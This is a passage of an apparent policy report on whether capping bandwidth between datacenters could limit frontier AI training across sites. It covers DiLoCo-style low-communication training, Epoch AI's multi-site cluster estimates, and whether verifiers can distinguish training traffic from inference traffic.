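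These methods would also need too much bandwidth. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) estimates that tensor parallelism needs 235 to 470 gigabytes per second (1.9 to 3.8 Tbit/s) per accelerator. A single accelerator would use more bandwidth than both sites need to exchange the gradients of DeepSeek-V3. Expert parallelism needs about half as much per accelerator.

Pipeline parallelism tolerates long distances better. Chen and colleagues simulated training Llama 3 405B in two datacenters and found that latencies from 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each stage of the pipeline took about 109 milliseconds to process each portion of the data. Bandwidth mattered much more. At 32 Gbit/s, a pipeline across the two datacenters was about three times as fast as data parallelism, and the advantage disappeared above roughly 8 Tbit/s.

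A developer under a link cap might therefore switch to a pipeline, but a 25 Gbit/s link would still be far too slow. Pipeline traffic grows with batch size. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token by 7,168 numbers, so a batch of 63 million tokens sends 7.2 terabits across the boundary in each direction. At 25 Gbit/s that takes almost five minutes, less than the seven minutes for gradients but still 14 times as long as the whole step on one site.

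*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) found in simulations that bandwidth dominates inside a datacenter, but latency becomes more important at metropolitan distances and beyond. One reason is the number of rounds in an all-reduce. A ring of n machines needs 2(n − 1) rounds, or 2,046 for 1,024 machines. If every round took 5 milliseconds, the exchange would last about 10 seconds.

Software avoids this by adding up the gradients inside each site first, as Nvidia's did, so the long-distance ring has only one member per site. Even a ring of 480 sites, each 100 kilometers from the next, would finish its 958 rounds in only about half a second. Arranging the sites as a tree would cut the number of rounds to about 18, although some of the links would be longer.

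Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider latency harder to overcome than limited bandwidth. Patel and colleagues agree, noting that a company already digging a trench can add fiber cheaply. But distance slows a data-parallel run so little that a link cap would have to rely on legal limits on bandwidth.

Links also have to be steady. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) warns that all-reduces are highly sensitive to jitter, or variation in delay, because every site has to wait for the slowest data. A failed chip can likewise stop a synchronous run at every site. Salpekar and colleagues found that a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of its time for training. Meta raised that share to 80% by letting the other copies of the model continue while one recovers. The same approach would suit a run across campuses,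 where each site holds at least one full copy.

### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster applies this kind of calculation to a far larger run than any company has attempted. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber joins its 23 sites in the eastern United States. The main assumptions are:

- about 3.7 million GPUs of Nvidia's GB200 generation, at 30% utilization
- a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, about 100 times as much computation as Grok 4
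- a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which four trillion are active for each token
- 2,000 trillion training tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion
- gradients of 16 bits per parameter

The run needs about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allowed roughly 5% of that time for the exchange and assumed no overlap with computation.

The gradients take up about 1.15 petabits. Data travels both ways around the ring, so each site divides its traffic between two neighbors, and each link carries about one copy of the gradients in each direction. At 6 petabits per second, the transfer takes about 190 milliseconds. The fiber adds 24 milliseconds of latency, for a total of nearly 220 milliseconds.

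Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The sites need most of that speed only to finish the exchange in a twentieth of the step. If they could spread the transfer over the full 4.8-second step, they would need about 0.23 petabits per second. Patel and colleagues expected companies to reach one petabit per second between regions.

Epoch AI priced the fiber at $290 million and the switches at $120 million. Most of the fiber cost is for burying the cable, at about $53,000 per kilometer. The 120 pairs of strands and their casing cost only about $6,700 per kilometer, so doubling the bandwidth along the same route would add roughly $150 million. The network would be about 0.2% of the total cost, since the datacenters would cost $90 billion to build and the servers another $150 billion. These prices leave out amplifiers, which Epoch AI expects to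 add less than $5 million.

Epoch AI concludes that a run of this size is technically feasible across dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart, and that a power shortage at any one site is unlikely to slow AI progress much. Its least certain assumption is the batch size, which it extrapolated from much smaller training runs. If batches could be no larger than DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds. A 220-millisecond exchange that did not overlap with computation would then cut multi-site efficiency to about 55%. To avoid that loss, the developer would have to overlap most of the exchange with computation or buy several times more bandwidth.

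## What low-communication training saves, and what it loses on slow links

A 25 Gbit/s cap on the link between two sites of 2,048 chips makes it pointless to train DeepSeek-V3 synchronously across them. Low-communication training avoids most of the exchange between the sites, so the chips spend less time waiting. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the same amount of computation may produce a worse model. How useful a link cap is depends on how fast quality falls as links get slower.

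### How DiLoCo combines separate copies

Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. DiLoCo replaces the devices with large groups of chips, such as whole datacenters.

Every site begins a round with the same parameters, θ. The round then has four stages:

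1. Site m takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, without contacting the other sites. At each step it computes a gradient gₘ and updates its copy: **θₘ ← InnerOpt(θₘ, gₘ)**.
2. The site calculates how far its copy has moved: **Δₘ = θ − θₘ**.
3. The M sites average these differences: **Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M**. Only this stage uses the long-distance links.
4. The software treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model: **θ ← OuterOpt(θ, Δ)**. Every site starts the next round from the result.

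InnerOpt is usually AdamW, a standard method for turning gradients into updates. OuterOpt usually includes momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one:

**v ← 0.9v + Δ**

**θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v)**

Here v is a fading sum of past movements and η is the outer learning rate, which sets the step size. The value of 0.9 comes from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), which tested outer learning rates between 0.2 and 1.

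Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. With no momentum and η = 1, the new value is 0.93, the average of the two copies. If the second site had moved the parameter to 1.06 instead, the average difference would be only 0.02, and most of the two sites' work on that parameter would cancel out. This is one way DiLoCo can waste computation even when no chip is idle.

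With H = 1 and plain averaging, the method is essentially data parallelism. Increasing H reduces the number of exchanges by the same factor. Synced's *DeepMind’s DiLoCo Revolutionizes Language Model Training with 500× Less Communication* (2023) reports that the first experiments reduced communication 500-fold and still outperformed fully synchronous training. However, the models were small, and later test results are more mixed.

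### Sending the model in pieces

The original method reduces the total amount of data but still sends it in bursts. If the two DeepSeek-V3 sites exchange a full set of 16-bit differences after every 24 steps, they compute for 240 seconds and then wait 429 seconds for the transfer over the 25 Gbit/s link. They compute 36% of the time, so together they do less work than one site would alone.

Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of DiLoCo, makes three changes. First, it divides the model into fragments, which the sites exchange at different times. Each fragment p has an offset tₚ, and the sites exchange it only at steps t where t mod H = tₚ. With 24 fragments and H = 24, they exchange one fragment at each step and every parameter once in 24 steps.

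The second change is overlap, meaning that the chips keep training while a fragment travels and apply the combined result a few steps later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) allowed a delay of two steps. The third change is to round the differences to 4 bits per parameter before sending them. In one of the paper's tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit exchange raised the model's prediction error by 0.09%. Rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%, so simple rounding seems to reach its limit at about 4 bits.

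For DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, one fragment in 24 amounts to

671 billion × 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 447 gigabits.

Two sites with 10-second steps therefore need about 45 Gbit/s in each direction, compared with 1.07 Tbit/s for ordinary data parallelism. At 4 bits they need 11 Gbit/s, which is below the cap.

The table compares the methods under a 25 Gbit/s cap. It counts training steps only and ignores any loss of quality.

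| Method | Average time per step | Output of two sites (one site = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism with perfect overlap | 429 seconds | 0.05 |
| DiLoCo, H = 24, no overlap | 28 seconds | 0.7 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 24, 16 bits | 18 seconds | 1.1 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 24, 4 bits | 10 seconds | 2.0 |

A developer who wants to keep 16-bit exchange could also raise H to 43. So a cap of 25 Gbit/s may not slow the chips at all.

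Other researchers are looking for stronger compression. *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* points out that most low-communication methods still send a full copy of the model's updates, which can be a bottleneck even between datacenters. With top-k sparsification, a site sends only the largest differences. Error feedback saves what compression left out and adds it to a later message. In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues study how well such compression works when a different optimizer takes the inner steps. A regulator therefore cannot treat 4 bits as a permanent minimum.

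### Sites that do not wait for one another

Streaming DiLoCo keeps all sites on the same schedule, so a breakdown at one of them can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google announced in April 2026, removes the common schedule. It divides the chips into learners, each with its own copy of the model, and adds a central synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer handles one fragment at a time:

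1. Each learner trains continuously and reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since its last update.
2. The synchronizer waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, called the quorum. Google set the quorum to one in most of its tests.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchronizer waits slightly longer so that more learners can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from those learners and combines their versions. A learner counts for more if it has processed more tokens, and for less if it spread the same tokens over more steps.
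5. It updates the shared fragment and sends it to the learners, which replace their own version and carry on.

A learner that has failed gets no weight in that round and catches up when it returns. This matters most for very large runs. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average, so a chip failed more than once a minute. Eight learners did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism, even with software that regroups the working chips after each failure. Dividing a run can therefore increase its output when failures are frequent, whether or not anyone caps the links.

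The team also simulated how much bandwidth a 5-billion-parameter model would need to keep its chips computing 90% of the time. All figures are in Gbit/s.

| Method | Two datacenters, 1-second steps | Two datacenters, 5-second steps | Eight datacenters, 1-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 104 | 21 | 183 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 1.7 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

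The reduction is about 60-fold in the first column, or 240-fold with compression. But the 1.7 Gbit/s figure looks too low, because the learners send one twenty-fourth of five billion 16-bit parameters, or 3.3 gigabits, every second. The simulation may give each fragment two steps to arrive without accounting for the next fragment sharing the link. The DeepSeek-V3 calculations above use the simple division, which gives the higher figure.

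*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, gives an even larger contrast for eight datacenters, 198 Gbit/s against 0.84 Gbit/s. The lower figure reflects both the new schedule and 4-bit compression. At 16 bits, the same simulation gives 3.3 Gbit/s for Decoupled DiLoCo.

Google also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the links between them carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in one datacenter, because each exchange finished within a single training step.

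Data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, as expected, since a full set of 16-bit gradients for this model takes between 38 and 96 seconds to send at those speeds. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. With a dedicated link, Nvidia's two sites lost less than 4% of their output in ordinary synchronous training. The slow baseline is therefore a poor guide to what companies gain from DiLoCo today, but the comparison would become realistic under a link cap, which would deliberately create the same shortage of bandwidth.

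### Time lost waiting and learning lost per operation

The evidence so far is mostly about keeping chips busy. To judge a link cap, one also has to know how much the model learns from the work they do. Multi-site efficiency for a low-communication run is the product of two fractions:

**multi-site efficiency = compute utilization × learning efficiency**

Compute utilization here is relative to a single site. Learning efficiency is the computation a single-site run would need to reach the same model quality, divided by the computation the linked sites used. INTELLECT-1's 38 minutes of work followed by seven minutes of exchange give a utilization of 84%, but these times don't measure its learning efficiency.

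A developer can trade model quality for hardware utilization. In one experiment, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners on two generations of TPU, which ran at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, the system did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, that rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short wait after the first learner brought the score back to 37.0 and kept useful work at 100%. Full utilization is therefore weak evidence by itself that a run was efficient.

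Charles and colleagues at Google made the most systematic measurements of learning. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies of each model that exchanged updates every 30 steps. They tuned each configuration separately and compared the evaluation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. All models of the same size were trained on the same number of tokens.

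Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. Between 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters, computation in the data-parallel runs rose 3.4-fold while the loss fell by only 5.4%. The last column below uses that relationship to estimate how much of the computation was wasted, compared with DiLoCo on a single site.

| Training method, 2.4 billion parameters | Loss | Difference from data parallelism | Estimated computation wasted |
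|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2.326 | – | – |
| DiLoCo, one copy | 2.317 | −0.4% | 0% (baseline) |
| DiLoCo, two copies | 2.323 | −0.1% | 6% |
| DiLoCo, four copies | 2.332 | +0.3% | 13% |
| DiLoCo, eight copies | 2.351 | +1.1% | 27% |

The row for one copy shows why the baseline matters. The outer step slightly improves the model even when there is no other copy to exchange updates with. DiLoCo with two copies beats data parallelism partly because of this improvement, but a developer with one large campus could get it too by using the same outer step. Compared with that developer, one with two sites wastes about 6% of the computation. The estimates are rough because they are converted from differences of a few thousandths in the loss.

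The penalty shrinks as models grow. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than with data parallelism at 35 million parameters, and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Charles and colleagues used these results to fit scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting how larger models will perform. They predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would reach a lower loss than data parallelism at several billion parameters, and runs at 4 billion and 10 billion confirmed this. Those runs needed less than a hundredth of the communication that data parallelism does. Exchanging only every 30 steps accounts for a factor of 30. The rest may come from DiLoCo's ability to work well with larger batches, which reduces the number of steps.

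The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested its own method with eight learners on models of up to 9 billion parameters. At 9 billion, DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. The team considers the two methods equal, but DiLoCo scored lower on six of the seven image tests at 9 billion parameters and on all seven at 5 billion.

Longer training seems to close that gap. The 9-billion-parameter model was trained on 141 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model would be. When the team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the two methods finished within 0.3 points of each other on both sets of tests. Small models with a mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek-V3 also uses, performed about as well as they did with data parallelism, even though each learner could balance the load among experts only within its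 own copy.

Other groups are less positive. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* treats lower quality in the combined model as a trade-off for less communication. *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source version that its developers used to train a model across four countries on two continents, concludes that the method is effective in specific scenarios but not necessarily a replacement for standard training. The Google team also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism, and further training after the main run did not close the gap. Differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement. A developer without Google's experience should probably expect a larger drop in quality than Google reports.

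### Why many small sites are harder to combine

A stricter per-site cap forces the developer to use more copies of the model. The Google team found that the differences Δₘ from separate learners point in almost unrelated directions. The average of M such differences is therefore only about 1/√M as long as each one, or 35% for eight learners and 25% for 16. Unless the developer compensates, the shared model moves too little in each round.

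Google's remedy is to average the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on image tests from 28 to 34, compared with 38 for data parallelism. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce the remaining gap.

The 480,000-H100 run would need five copies under a cap of 100,000 chips per site, which is well within the range of these experiments, but it would need 48 under a cap of 10,000, which is not. A low site cap could therefore make a link cap more effective, if the developer cannot join neighboring sites with faster links and treat them as one learner.

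Researchers are also changing which sites exchange data with each other. In Pluralis' *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, each site averages its parameters with those of only a few others at a time, a procedure called gossip. The sites never hold exactly the same model, but repeated rounds bring their models closer together. Koneputugodage (2026) presents this as a way to overlap more communication with computation and to keep training when a connection fails. A slow or broken link affects the sites at its two ends before it affects the rest, so a regulator could not stop such a run by interrupting one link.

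### What different caps would do

The developer can fit under a lower cap by letting the sites work alone for longer between exchanges. The table shows how much longer for DeepSeek-V3 on two sites of 2,048 chips, if the link carries data all the time and the chips never wait. The run would last about 27 days, at 235,000 steps of 10 seconds each.

| Cap per site, each way | Time for one full 16-bit exchange | Steps between exchanges at 4 bits | Exchanges in the whole run at 4 bits |
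|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 7.2 minutes | 11 | 22,000 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 3 hours | 270 | 880 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 30 hours | 2,700 | 88 |
| 8 Mbit/s | 15.5 days | 34,000 | 7 |

At 25 Gbit/s, the sites can exchange updates more often than in Google's scaling-law experiments. If the 6% estimate for two copies holds for a model of this size, multi-site efficiency is about 0.94 and the run takes 29 days, instead of 55 on one capped site. The cap would delay the developer by less than two days compared with using the same total compute at a single site.

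At 1 Gbit/s, the interval between synchronizations is still shorter than the 500 steps in the original DiLoCo experiments, though those used far smaller models. Some loss of learning is likely, but probably not enough to make the second site useless, which would require learning efficiency to fall below one half.

Somewhere below 1 Gbit/s, the interval between exchanges becomes longer than the evidence covers. At 100 Mbit/s, it is more than five times as long as in the original experiments. At 8 Mbit/s, the sites could complete only one full exchange at 16 bits before the run ended, or seven at 4 bits, so they would be training nearly separate models. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mbit/s for every 128 chips would allow a site of this size 16 Mbit/s, which puts their proposal at the bottom of the table.

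A fixed bandwidth cap is more restrictive for larger runs. For the 480,000-H100 run on five sites, with batches of 63 million tokens and 4-bit updates, a 25 Gbit/s cap would allow an exchange every 130 steps if the model used all its parameters for every token. If the model had the same ratio of total to active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, the interval would be about 2,400 steps, well beyond those tested in the original experiments. Batches ten times larger would shorten it to about 240 steps.

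A cap of 25 Gbit/s per site has little effect on a run the size of DeepSeek-V3, and its effect on a frontier run is uncertain. A developer could respond with larger batches, stronger compression or a model with fewer inactive parameters. Each choice might reduce efficiency somewhat, but together they seem unlikely to cause the 80% loss that would make five sites no better than one.

### How close the experiments come to frontier scale

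Most of the careful comparisons involve small runs. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 10-billion-parameter model of Charles and colleagues took about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's longest 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22. Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as many operations as the Decoupled DiLoCo run.

Covenant-72B is much closer. The Google team lists its method among the variants of DiLoCo. One uncompressed exchange of 72 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take more than five hours over a typical home connection of 60 Mbit/s, so such a run depends on heavy compression as well as rare exchanges. Covenant-72B had about 20 simultaneous participants, more than the number of learners in Google's tests, and used about a seventh of the computation of DeepSeek-V3 and a thousandth of Grok 4's. The resulting model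 was good enough to show that the method works at this size, but without an identical model trained on one site for comparison, nobody can calculate how much learning the run lost.

Some researchers have partially trained larger models. Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a variant that its developers tested on a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbit/s links. They report that it was 357 times as fast as standard training on the same links, with negligible harm to the model's progress. The speedup depends on a very slow baseline, as in Google's 12-billion-parameter run. Because the training was only partial, the test cannot show a penalty that appears late in training.

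In November 2026, the company Core Automation reportedly trained a model of about 32 billion parameters across 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) over links of 25 Gbit/s. If the second-hand accounts are accurate, the run is close to a direct test of the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Exchanging all 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 20 seconds at that speed. With 24 fragments and 4-bit updates, the sites would need to transfer data for only 0.2 seconds per step, so the reported bandwidth is more than sufficient. However, the model is about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

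Applying these results to frontier runs therefore requires extrapolation, but the trends mostly favor the developer. Google found that the penalty shrinks with larger models and longer training, and frontier runs have both. But they also use far more chips, which shortens the steps and leaves less time for each exchange. According to the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, distributed computing will probably supplement the largest clusters without replacing them, because the most tightly coupled training still needs purpose-built facilities. That is plausible while companies are free to build such facilities. Under a per-site cap, however, the alternative to five linked sites would be one small site, and the five would still be ahead even after a substantial loss of efficiency.

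### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning gives the developer another way to use several sites, because most of the computation can go into generating attempts at problems, which is ordinary inference. The chips that do this compute no gradients, and separate groups of them don't need to communicate with each other. They send text to the group of chips that trains the model and occasionally receive an updated version.

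The text takes very little bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart estimate how fast a campus of 100,000 H100s could read text. Even if the campus could write text at that speed, it would send only about 0.5 Gbit/s, which is 2% of a 25 Gbit/s cap.

Sending out the new model is the larger task. A 16-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3 takes 7.2 minutes to send at 25 Gbit/s. Each campus can forward the data as it arrives, so the trainer does not have to send a separate copy to every campus. INTELLECT-2 succeeded with slightly outdated copies of the model, so a delay of several minutes should be tolerable.

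With INTELLECT-2's four-to-one division of work, one campus of 100,000 H100s could act as the trainer while four others of the same size generated text for it. The developer would use 500,000 chips for one job, and no campus would exceed the per-site cap. Only the trainer has to fit on a single site, and the developer can split it with DiLoCo if it becomes too large.

A much lower link cap would slow this arrangement but might not prevent it. For reinforcement learning, where the cap applies matters far more than its total. If a regulator applied Scher and Thiergart's total of about 0.8 Gbit/s at the edge of such a campus, the text would still fit, and a new copy of the model would take 3.7 hours to arrive. If the cap applied to each pod separately, as Scher and Thiergart propose, every pod would need its own copy, which would take about four months to arrive at 1 Mbit/s.

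## Whether training traffic can be told apart from other traffic between datacenters

A link cap strict enough to hinder low-communication training would also restrict everything else a developer sends between its campuses. A regulator could instead limit only training traffic, or leave the links uncapped and ban training across them. Both rules require a verifier to recognize training traffic on links that also carry users' requests, backups and copies of models. A small group of chips sends enormously different amounts of data in training and in ordinary use. The difference is much smaller between whole campuses, and low-communication training can eliminate it.

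### How the flows differ

Companies built most links between datacenters for purposes other than training. 1Finity (2026), a maker of network equipment, lists disaster recovery, storage replication and moving workloads between sites. AI developers also use such links to carry users' requests and the model's answers, back up training runs, and send new models to the sites that will run them.

The table compares these flows, using DeepSeek-V3 as the example where model size matters. It assumes that a backup of a training run is four times as large as the model.

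| Traffic | Volume | Direction | Timing | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients in ordinary training across two sites | 10.7 terabits per step | Equal both ways | Every step, seconds apart | The same site throughout the run |
| Updates in low-communication training | 2.7 terabits per full exchange at 4 bits | Equal both ways | Every few dozen or few hundred steps, or in a steady stream of pieces | The same few sites throughout the run |
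| User requests and answers | About 250 bytes per token of streamed text | Both ways, often more out than in | Follows customer demand | Many customers |
| Storage replication | Depends on how fast the stored data changes | Mostly one way | Irregular bursts | Fixed partner sites |
| Backup of a training run | 43 terabits | One way | On a schedule | A storage site |
| Model weights | 10.7 terabits per copy | One way | With each new version | Every site that runs the model |

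Traffic volume alone is a poor way to identify training, because backups can use about as much bandwidth. If a developer backed up the DeepSeek-V3 run to another site once an hour, the link would carry an average of 12 Gbit/s. Training the same model across two sites of 2,048 chips, using Streaming DiLoCo at 4 bits, takes about 11 Gbit/s.

The direction of traffic helps more, because a backup flows one way, while sites that train together must both send and receive. But two campuses that store each other's backups also send similar amounts each way. Timing is an imperfect guide too. Ordinary training sends a burst at every step, but Streaming DiLoCo spreads its exchanges out, and other traffic also comes in bursts. For example, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* cites a DeepSeek storage system that averages about 3 gigabytes per second and peaks at 40.

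Training traffic is easiest to distinguish from user traffic by its destination. A training run sends data between the same few sites for weeks, while a model's answers go to a changing set of customers. Destination does not distinguish training from replication or backup, which also run between fixed sites. Reinforcement learning across sites is even harder to recognize, because it mostly sends text one way and new model weights the other, and developers also send both in ordinary operations.

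### What encryption hides

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size, timing or direction. It also usually leaves the sender's and receiver's addresses readable, since routers need them to deliver the message. If a company encrypts everything on the link between two campuses, including the addresses, an outsider watching the fiber can learn at most how much data passes and when.

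Sources differ on how much of the traffic at a datacenter's edge is encrypted. Cankaya expects much of it to be readable, because AI providers usually decrypt customers' messages at smaller facilities closer to the users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that data arrives encrypted and that a gateway inside the site decrypts it.

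A developer normally holds the encryption keys for traffic between its own campuses and could give them to a verifier once they are no longer in use. The exception is hardware that keeps keys secret even from its owner. Cankaya considers such hardware rare in frontier AI today, but Nvidia is moving toward it.

Even without the encryption keys, a verifier can learn which machines work together. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes software for diagnosing problems on training platforms, whose operators know which machines each customer rents but not which jobs run on them. The software uses flow records, which list the pairs of machines that exchanged data. Chips in a training job communicate only with each other, in a fixed pattern, so the software merges two groups of chips whenever a record connects them, until each remaining group corresponds to one job. About a minute of records is enough. The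 records don't include traffic inside a single machine, because it never reaches the network switches.

If one of these groups included chips at two campuses, a regulator would have good reason to ask what they were doing. This would not prove that the chips were training a model, because the chips that serve one large model also form a fixed group, as do storage servers that copy one another's data. The regulator would also need reliable flow records, which normally come from the developer's own equipment.

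### The July 2026 experiment

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested whether the amount of traffic alone can distinguish training from inference. The test was not fully independent, because their supervisor, Aaron Scher, had earlier proposed the limit of 1 Mbit/s per pod with Lisa Thiergart.

The experiment used two servers rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each had two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link connected the servers. A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database. Most of the results are averages over five minutes, or about 20 readings.

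For training, they fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model. Both runs divided the model's parameters among all four GPUs, so the nodes had to exchange parameters in every forward pass and gradients in every backward pass. For inference, they used one model to answer written questions, another to draw images and a third to make five-second videos.

Training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo and 500 steps between exchanges reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

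| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training | Almost none between exchanges, then spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 kilobytes per second (kB/s) |
| Video generation | Below 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), with longer gaps between bursts |
| Text | About 10 kB/s |

Image generation sent more data than video generation because each video takes much longer to compute. The inference figures exclude the initial model loading, when traffic briefly exceeded 1 MB/s.

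Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) between nodes. In their tests, an alarm set at that level went off during ordinary training and the DiLoCo run but not during inference. A second alarm goes off when traffic exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour, because the total is a more reliable signal than the rate at any one moment.

DiLoCo would have triggered the alarm even if it had streamed the same data continuously instead of sending it in spikes. At 2 to 3 GB/s, the ordinary run would have taken about an hour to an hour and a half to send its 10 terabytes. Spread evenly over the same period, DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would average at least 20 MB/s. Compressing the updates from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the average only to about 5 MB/s.

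A verifier could also enforce 1 MB/s as a hard limit instead of using it to trigger an alarm. The ordinary run would then need about 116 days to send its data, and the DiLoCo run about 28 hours. This would make ordinary training impractical at this scale, but would add only about a day to the DiLoCo run.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their work a starting point and describe many limitations. The most serious is that the monitoring software ran on machines that the inspected party would control, so that party could easily falsify the readings. Under their proposed procedure, the verifier supplies the software, and the developer installs it and vouches for the results. Security hardware could strengthen that assurance, but the prototype had none.

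The other limitations concern how well the test represents a real datacenter:

- Four GPUs and small models are a weak basis for conclusions about clusters that combine several kinds of parallelism. Connections inside each node were also about 20 times slower than in production systems.
- The monitor covered only the main network port and the connections inside each node. A complete system would have to cover every port, including those for managing the machines.
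- Readings every 15 seconds can miss short bursts.
- The workloads did not include the small experiments that take up much of a developer's computing time, or uses other than AI, such as weather simulation.
- The tests did not include reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of the parameters. Both send less data between nodes than ordinary training.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest starting negotiations at a limit of 1 to 10 Mbit/s between nodes and raising it for a developer that can show its inference needs more. To let a developer load new models, a verifier could permit rare bursts above the limit, or first inspect the model on a server it trusts.

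### From one node to a whole campus

The experiment measured traffic between nodes, but a link cap applies to traffic between sites. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU serving a model of DeepSeek-V3's size handles about 10,000 tokens per second at most. At two bytes per token, a node of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 MB/s. If a campus has 100,000 GPUs that all serve text at this rate, its traffic is

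100,000 ÷ 72 × 1.4 MB/s ≈ 2 GB/s, or about 16 Gbit/s.

This estimate is only illustrative. It leaves out images, backups and everything else a campus sends, and it assumes that every chip is busy with text, which would be true of few campuses. It still shows how the comparison with training changes at a larger scale.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training on a single node needs roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text. The ratio is much lower for a campus. In the example of 480,000 H100s on five sites, each site needs about 13 Tbit/s for ordinary training if the model uses all its parameters for every token, which is about 800 times the text estimate. The ratio is lower because text traffic grows in proportion to the number of nodes, while a campus sends out only one combined set of gradients however many nodes it has.

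Low-communication training can remove the remaining factor of 800. If campuses make one full exchange of 4-bit updates every 200 steps, each needs only 16 Gbit/s, the same as the text estimate. A model with DeepSeek-V3's share of inactive parameters would need about 3,700 steps between exchanges to stay within 16 Gbit/s, far more than the 500 in DiLoCo's first experiments. An allowance based on text might therefore still hinder some frontier runs, but a verifier could no longer assume that all traffic below it was inference.

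A realistic allowance might also be much larger. The table scales several estimates of inference traffic up to 100,000 GPUs. The estimates vary partly because the rows use different chips and models.

| Estimate | Traffic it covers | Total for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Reading text, at 17 bits per token | 0.5 Gbit/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Text, at two bytes per token | 16 Gbit/s |
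| Lucid Computing | Incoming text, with an allowance for packaging | 56 to 67 Gbit/s |
| Cankaya | Streamed answers, at 250 bytes per token | 300 Gbit/s |
| Lucid Computing | Incoming requests with many images | 330 to 670 Gbit/s |

Cankaya's figure is high because chatbots send much more data than the text of their answers. OpenAI's streaming format puts each token in its own message, along with the model's name, the time and other labels. A message that delivers the word "Hello" is 228 characters long.

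If a regulator allowed every campus 300 Gbit/s to serve customers in this format, that would also be ample for low-communication training. Each site in the example could complete a full 4-bit exchange every 11 steps, or about every 200 steps if the model had DeepSeek-V3's share of inactive parameters. The regulator could require developers to remove the packaging before the data reached the measured link, but serving images would still require a large allowance.

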